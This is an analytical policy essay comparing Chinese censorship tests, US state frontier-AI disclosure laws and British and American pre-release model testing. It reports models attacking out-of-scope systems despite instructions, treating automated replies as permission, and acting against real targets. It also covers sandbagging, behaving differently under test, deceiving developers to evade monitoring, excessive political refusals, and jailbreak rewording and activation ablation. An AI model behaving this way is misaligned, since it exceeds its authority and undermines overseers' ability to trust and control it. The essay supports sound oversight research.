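Neutrality will be hard to verify from these documents. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic scored Claude 94% for political even-handedness on an evaluation Anthropic designed. Another vendor's 94% on a different evaluation could mean something quite different. There is also no agreed neutral point to measure from. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. American models differed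 significantly from one another on progressive values, so an official would have to decide which to call neutral.

The word "intentionally" adds another difficulty, because a model can acquire a slant that nobody chose. Fortune describes a paper in *Nature* for which researchers looked for Chinese state-coordinated media in models' training data. GPT-4, Claude Opus and other Western models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. Testing a model's answers could reveal such a slant, but an agency could establish intent only with evidence of what the developer did.

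### Measured refusals in Chinese models

Chinese models refuse more political questions than Western ones. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how models from China and elsewhere answered 145 political questions. CEIAS reports refusal rates of 30 to 60% for the Chinese models and 0 to 3% for the Western ones. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers, and the gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison does not show that regulation caused the difference.

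In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a cleverer design. They set the same 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. They sent every version in English to four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) and four American ones.

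| Setting of the request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi supplied a practical plan when a user asked for help organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request named Chinese cities, it refused and pointed to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the requested activity is identical. But the American models were also more cautious about China, and they don't have to pass a Chinese test before serving American users. Some of the difference may therefore have another cause, such as caution about what might happen to a user who organises a petition in China.

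The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help in organising people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worried more about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Under the standard, providers should answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal or unhealthy content, so these refusals look excessive even by official rules. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers find it safer to refuse too much. The official test for over-refusal would detect this only if its bank of questions that models should answer included such criticism.

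Liu and colleagues also compared how much more often Chinese and American models refused harmful political requests than other harmful requests. The estimated difference between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two permissive American models. The evidence that Chinese models treat requests about China differently is much stronger than the evidence that they are more cautious about politics in general. Neither result isolates the effect of the filing rules.

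### Changed answers or a changed disposition

A provider could pass by training its model on the questions in the bank. The standard even lists a similar process as an example of a suitable safety measure: keeping a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model, and then retesting. If the provider reuses those questions in the assessment, a good score may show little more than that the model has learned to handle them. Monthly updates to the bank help somewhat.

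Liu and colleagues wrote their requests for the experiment, so rehearsal does not explain why the Chinese models responded consistently to the combination of China and collective action. Training has evidently given these models a general tendency, but it is shallow. In a separate, preliminary test, an automated search reworded requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, with up to 64 attempts each, and obtained the requested help in 74.5% of cases.

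The tendency also takes different forms in different languages. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers deflected the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found a larger shift within Alibaba's Qwen family. He asked successive open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and had another AI system rate each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure government talking points).

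| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

An auditor who counted refusals would conclude that Qwen3.5 had become completely open. The slant scores are rough, because AI judges agreed with a human on only 54 to 57% of answers in a related task, and the scores rest on only 16 questions. When Frank first screened many models with eight sensitive questions and eight matching ones about Western events, Kimi K2 appeared to censor the Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often. The gap fell to 9 points when he used 32 of each.

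Frank also trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to distinguish sensitive questions from ordinary ones. It was right every time, but it was also right every time when he shuffled the labels at random, because 48 prompts are too few to constrain a classifier that uses thousands of numbers per prompt. So he trained it on five sensitive topics and tested it on a sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. One of the eight was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which suggests that a model can recognise a sensitive topic without having learned the Chinese government's line on it.

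To see whether this recognition affected the answers, he removed it. If *h* is an activation and *v* is the direction (of length 1) that separates sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, the altered activation is

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where α sets the strength of the intervention. Frank concludes that this removes censorship and leaves accurate answers in three of the four models he tried. His human-coded results are less impressive. Out of 32 answers from those three models, 15 were accurate before the change and 17 out of 32 after it, while evasive answers fell from six to four. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but named the wrong event in 39% of its answers, for example Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen.

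Other work on model internals supports the idea that training installed something specific. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 before and after its later training and found that China-sensitive topics stood out more than any other group. The same comparison on Meta's Llama 2 showed no such pattern. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

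A pass in the official test therefore shows how a model answers questions like those in the bank when they are asked in the same form and language. It does not show that the model has lost the knowledge behind a forbidden answer, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A shallow change may still satisfy a government that wants only to keep ordinary users away from certain content. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that censorship can work by making information harder to get, since most people give up early.

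### The case for fixed lists

Testing outputs against a list takes little work. If judging an answer takes two minutes, one person can judge the 1,000 hand-checked answers in about 33 hours, without access to the weights. By contrast, tracing the mechanism behind even one answer is still a research project, and China completed 133 filings in September and October 2026. Lists also let officials hold every provider to the same 31 risks and pass marks, which the American principles do not. But providers' results are less comparable than they look, because the standard sets the size and coverage of each question bank but not the questions themselves. Frequent updates to the banks make the results even less comparable, although they also make it harder to rehearse answers.

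Enforcement is the strongest part of the case. Each check ends in a finding of compliant or non-compliant, and any user can see whether an app displays a filing number. An American agency that wanted to end a contract over "ideological dogmas" would face a much longer dispute with the vendor. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of its standard, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. That is a good reason to doubt enforcement of the training data sampling, which happens inside the company, but a weaker reason to doubt enforcement of the output test, which an official can repeat.

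China's test is also better designed than a count of refusals, because assessors judge what the model says when it does answer, but they judge it against the official list of risks. An answer that repeats the government's account of Tiananmen would presumably pass, so the newest Qwen models could do very well on the questions where Frank rated them worst.

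## Registries and disclosure laws that describe the developer

A government can also keep a registry of models without testing them, by requiring developers to report what they have built. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed this two years before California passed the first American law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. New York and Illinois have since followed California. Unlike the proposed registry, which would mainly describe models, the state laws mainly require information about the companies that make them.

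### The registry and its off-switch

A developer would tell the registry how much computing power and data it used in training, where the data came from, and how many parameters (weights) the model has. It would also report the tests it had run and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The weights and data files would stay with the company. A developer that filed an incomplete or deceptive report would face penalties, including removal from the registry. The duty would start with models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Hadfield explains that this threshold marked the limit of governments' knowledge, not the start of danger, and that she and her co-authors expected it to move.

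Only the government would see the reports. Hadfield compares this to taxation, where officials examine a firm's commercial details without publishing them. By reading reports from every developer, officials would see the whole field and build the expertise that governments lack. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a longer proposal written with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, describes the register as a centralised national database. Confidentiality would prevent outside researchers from checking a developer's claims or noticing what the officials had missed.

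Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check its registration, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work. Their software might do this each time it sent the model a request. Foreign developers would have to register to sell access in the country.

The same check would let officials stop a model quickly. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that its competitors had not yet tested for, officials could suspend the registrations of the affected models. Customers' checks would then fail, and any business that kept using the models would risk a penalty. Officials only need to identify a model to suspend it, but knowing when to do so is harder, because a developer could fill in the registry form honestly and still omit a capability that nobody had noticed. Suspension would also have little effect on a model that only its developer uses, since it has no customers.

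President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained a small part of this scheme. It required developers to tell the government when they were training a model above a set size and to share the results of certain safety tests. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

### Three state laws with much the same wording

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of California's current law, SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the vetoed bill as including mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

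California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), became the model for the New York and Illinois laws. New York enacted its law in December 2025 and soon rewrote it to match California's more closely. The current version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois adopted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026.

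All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later training. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed this threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenues, including those of affiliated companies, were above $500 million in the previous year.

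When a developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer may put all this in a system card. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

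A large developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds, how it reviews the safeguards before release, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses its own safeguards and sets its own thresholds for danger, and the laws set no minimum standard for those thresholds. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework.

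| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Company filing in January 2027, framework and audit in January 2028 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with the Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
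| Company filing required to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These disclosures omit most of what the registry would hold. None of the three laws lists computing power, number of parameters or training data as a required disclosure, although computing power determines whether the law applies. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which models are covered. California's Department of Technology must consider this problem when it reviews the state law's definitions, which is due by January 2027.

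The filings in New York and Illinois look more like registration, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. But the filing lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so a company with ten models could use the same form for all of them. New York's office can require further information, perhaps including details about the models. Neither state makes customers check that a developer has filed, so there is no equivalent of Hadfield's off-switch. Illinois charges companies with revenues of at least $500 million $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 a year.

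### What only officials see, and what they don't

Large developers in all three states must send officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records laws. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments to SB 53 removed the assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. The reporting requirement improves on the 2023 proposal in one respect, since officials learn something about models that have no customers yet.

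Developers must also report critical safety incidents confidentially. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
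- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original information for five years. The state laws do not require developers to routinely send officials the unredacted versions, so officials usually read the same redacted copy as the public. Under the 2023 proposal, the state would have seen trade secrets that were withheld from the public.

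### Auditors and verifiers

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive a redacted copy of the report, so the auditor may see more than the state does.

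The auditor has to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. An auditor might have to run the model to check a promise in the framework. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible or the model is safe, so a company could pass by faithfully following weak rules.

California considered a similar duty. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, after a delay to let the young AI-auditing industry grow. The enacted law dropped the audits and instead requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties. A developer that seldom uses them can apparently comply by saying so.

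On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills meant to increase the supply of such auditors. The first, SB 813, is titled "Independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect in January and requires these organisations to have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. However, California has no general register of AI models, and SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor.

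### Whether any of this requires interpretability

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require a developer to describe its procedures and summarise its assessments. They do not mention interpretability, and a developer can meet these requirements with black-box tests alone. SB 813 would require a verifier to use credible methods, which could include studying a model's internals but would not have to.

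A company can still make interpretability work legally binding by promising to do it. If a large developer's framework says that researchers will examine a model's activations for signs of deception before every release, and the developer skips the examination, it has violated its framework and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. A competitor that never promised the examination faces no such penalty, and the developer may remove its promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to keep such research out of the framework.

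Internal legibility matters most in the definition of a critical incident, although the laws do not state this. Suppose a model in ordinary use inside its developer breaks into another company's database and causes $5 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. The damage is far below $1 billion and the developer's own weights are untouched, so the first three situations probably do not apply. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls and this had materially increased catastrophic risk. Forged log entries might be enough to establish deception without examining the model's internals. If the model merely left something out of its account of its actions, evidence from its internals could help show whether the omission was deception or a mistake.

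The developer does not have to look for that evidence. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" a critical incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, lists "discovers" among the terms the law leaves undefined. In New York and Illinois, it is enough that the developer knows facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which makes it harder for a company to ignore what its staff have already seen. But a company with better tools for reading its models would still find more incidents to report than one that never looked.

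### The first year of compliance

Publishing a document is the easiest duty to check. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 before the law took effect. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 and released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. Mondaq describes OpenAI's framework as voluntary but designed to fit all three state laws. Companies that accept a law this readily may already be doing roughly what it requires. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily.

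An outside reader can check whether a framework covers the ten topics on California's list, but it is much harder to find out whether the company follows what it publishes. Only the company knows, for example, whether staff reviewed the safeguards before a release. The state was also slow to set up incident reporting. When the law was new, the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system, and Mondaq notes that developers had to use the contact details on the office's website.

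California is due to publish its first official figures on incidents and whistleblower reports in 2027. New York's figures on incidents are due in 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029. All will be anonymous totals, so they could show that developers reported six incidents, but not whether one company reported all six or whether a different company withheld a report of another.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the first year as a time for design choices. They examine, among other questions, which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They write that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and that California will need to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.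 The example of the $5 million break-in suggests that the definition may be one obstacle. Cuéllar, who helped write both this report and the 2023 proposal, has since joined Anthropic.

SB 53 gives officials few ways to verify companies' claims, although Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the Californian approach as empowering government bodies to do so. Officials receive reports, and the Attorney General can sue over false statements or broken commitments, but the law creates no programme of inspections. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will therefore depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

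Whistleblowers are a weak check on what developers disclose. SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, and late amendments excluded contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that these changes narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A researcher who studied a model's internals out of scientific interest might not qualify, even if she found a serious problem. She could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

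The penalties are modest too. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The maximum in SB 53 was $10 million until the late amendments, according to the California Legislature analysis. New York's original maximums were ten times the present ones, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. All three laws apply these penalties only to large developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

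### Paperwork and opaque models

Critics commonly object that such laws make a company's paperwork legible but leave the model as opaque as before. Stanford Law School argues that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation recall that even Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough". The phrase "disclosure of intentions" is a little unfair, since large developers must also publish summaries of their test results and report actual incidents, but the company chooses the tests and writes the summaries. Someone who read every document the three laws require would know a good deal about how the company makes decisions, but might have no idea why its model refuses one request and grants another.

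Supporters reply that states have to start with information because they do not yet know what to require. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Hadfield argues more specifically that her registry would force developers to maintain good internal knowledge of what they are building. A company that has to report its tests and known risks must at least collect them in one place, and a state can ask for them later.

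The state laws support part of this reply. An assessment of internal risks, sent to officials every three months, creates a dated record of what a company believed. After a disaster, an Attorney General could compare that record with the company's public statements. Illinois also requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. They must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make companies easier to compare.

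This knowledge is mostly about the developer's conduct. It would help a court decide whether the company had lied or broken a promise, which doesn't require knowing how the model works. Explaining the model's behaviour would require the model itself, and probably records of what it was doing at the time. None of the three laws lists weights or activations among the records a developer must keep. If a company deleted a model after withdrawing it, investigators could read the company's framework, risk summaries and audit reports but could not test a hypothesis about why the model had failed.

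## Government testing before release in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have both arranged to test frontier models before release. Officials can then examine a model themselves instead of relying on what its developer writes about it. They can choose the tasks, switch off the safety filters, use as much computing as they can afford and repeat the test. Britain publishes many of its results, while the United States classifies its benchmarks.

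The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24, according to its list of its own posts. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements like the one described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In its *Incident Report*, AISI calls its test conditions "deliberately permissive", because it disables some safety filters to find out what a model could do if misused. It sometimes receives successive versions of the same model, which can differ greatly.

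### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's best-known test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack, and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI counts how many steps the model completes.

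Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to finish the test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts later that month. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave updated figures for both models.

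| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete takeovers | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 | About 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If a model succeeds in three of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more by chance almost one time in five. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which models an attack on an industrial control system, gives better evidence of improvement. The earlier version never completed it, and the newer one did so in three of ten attempts.

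AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The simulation had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result could not show how it would do against a well-protected target. However, the models were still improving as they approached the token limit, and a higher limit would probably have raised their scores.

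AISI's shorter tasks were already too easy. AISI uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit low because otherwise the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

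Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The simulation has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168.

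Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. The difference between 23 successes and none is still far too large to be due to luck.

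Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued public advice based on the result. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old systems they cannot properly monitor or patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. None of this advice depends on knowing which processes inside GPT-6.2 Astra produce its skill.

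### Attacks that nobody requested

Capability tests measure what a model can do when told to, but AISI has also tested whether models stay within limits on what they may attack. In September 2026, it reported on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated security tests. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on outside software that other programs rely on, although that software was out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the safeguards. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

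GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It looks like the least obedient of the three models by number of attacks, but the most careful by number of requests for permission. AISI thinks the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This possibility is the main limitation of the result and a problem for model testing generally.

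There is similar doubt about an incident in AISI's own testing that July. During 122 attempts at two security challenges with live internet access, AISI found 19 cases in which AI agents took unsanctioned action online, some of it directed at real people and organisations. AISI knew of no resulting harm. According to the AISI paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, recognised that the people were real. This matters for deciding what to fix, because a model that mistakes real targets for simulated ones may need better information, whereas a model that knowingly attacks real ones has a much worse fault.

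AISI studies model internals. In July 2025 it published an introduction to its work on white-box control, which uses a model's internals to help control it. That December it reported on a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. In May 2026 its Model Transparency team published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. But AISI's accounts of the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 tests describe what the models accomplished and contain no readings of activations. A model's success in taking over a network is direct evidence that it can do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that deliberately stopped short would get the same score as one that could not finish.

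### Thirty days before the trusted partners

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also works through voluntary agreements. OpenAI credits CAISI with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and with showing that an attack combining them with other techniques worked about half the time. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes how CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the White House was considering putting the security agencies in charge of reviewing new models.

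President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies had 60 days to develop the process and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access.

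Under the framework, the government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release could come later, after a period with those partners, though news reports often describe the 30 days as the time before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House postponed the signing after the industry complained of overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

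The order does not specify whether access includes the weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that participating companies may face more questions about a model's architecture, training data and safety tests. But the benchmark itself concerns cyber capabilities, which officials can measure by giving the model tasks, as AISI does. The Congressional Research Service report also points out that a voluntary scheme misses any model whose developer does not take part.

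### The suspension of Fable 5 and the restriction of GPT-5.6

The order had been in force for less than a month when the government restricted two models. The first was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was already public. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June essay by a former White House AI staffer, attributes the decision to security fears. The government used an export-control order, and the shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Customers learned without warning that the government could shut off a supplier they depended on.

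Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The restriction lasted two weeks. By early August about 100 organisations had approved access to models under the emerging process, but the government had not published how it chose them.

Little is known about the grounds in either case. The Congressional Research Service describes Anthropic's model only as "showing advanced cyber capabilities", without specifying how advanced it was or what Anthropic could have changed. AISI later disclosed that the Sol version of GPT-5.6 had never solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test. That doesn't settle whether the restriction was justified, since GPT-5.6 may have been dangerous even if it couldn't solve that test.

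The executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, but it leaves intact any powers the government has under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue merely because officials kept a model for 40 days when the order says 30. Hyperdimensional therefore describes the voluntary programme as a licensing regime in practice. That description fits the events of June fairly well, although both restrictions ended within weeks.

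### The framework from August to December

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller companies and open-source developers were mostly left out of the previews. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for the framework's publication, and on September 10 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House still had not released it.

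Days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. AISI still published a joint assessment with CAISI in July, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. The public could not read the judgements behind the restrictions on two American models.

The administration's latest steps concern companies' own controls. On December 3, officials met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a separate voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones do not include publishing the review framework.

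### A readable model and an unreadable judgement

MacIver's point that legibility depends on the reader applies to the government as well as to the model. The NSA can run a model through its benchmark, compare it with others and apply a threshold, so the model is legible enough for the NSA to make its decision. That decision may be illegible to everyone else. A developer that doesn't know the threshold cannot tell how far its model exceeded it, a court has no published standard against which to review the decision, and the public may not even know that a review took place. Interpretability would not help, because Anthropic could have understood every computation inside Fable 5 and still not known what the government required.

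In June the administration may not have had a settled judgement to disclose. Hyperdimensional argues that it did not know what would make it comfortable with a broad release, and that few of the officials involved had experience with frontier AI. If that is right, the government could not have published its criteria, and its real fault was acting before it had any. Classified thresholds have existed since August, and the argument is now about whether to disclose them.

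There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that had the benchmark could train its model to do badly on it to escape review, much as a Chinese provider can prepare its model for the questions in its own test bank. A hostile government could learn from detailed results which model to steal or which kind of attack American agencies cannot yet stop. Developers may also share more about an unreleased model if officials promise confidentiality, which the executive order provides for. De Mooy, who wants much more disclosure, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

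These reasons apply less to the rules of the process. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware, where the government kept its methods of assessment secret but published limits, such as key lengths, that let companies work out their obligations. She wants AI developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. Stan argues that without this predictability, the companies that saw the draft have an advantage over those that did not. Delay is also expensive, because developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months on the market.

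A published capability threshold would be harder to specify than a key length. Suppose the government reviewed any model that completed The Last Ones in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60% would escape review by chance about one time in six, and a model with a true rate of 30% would be reviewed about one time in seven. More attempts would reduce both errors. The rule would also have to specify the token budget and whether the safety filters are on. The developer could not know before training ended whether a model would meet the threshold, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show.

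The amount of computing used in training is easier to predict, so California, New York and Illinois all use it. De Mooy regards it as a useful screen but a poor definition of risk, because later training can greatly improve a model with little additional computing. She suggests that the government publish a screen based on computing or broad capabilities and keep its detailed tests classified. This seems the best compromise available, because a developer could stay below the screen only by using less computing or building a less capable model, but could easily cheat if it had the secret test questions.

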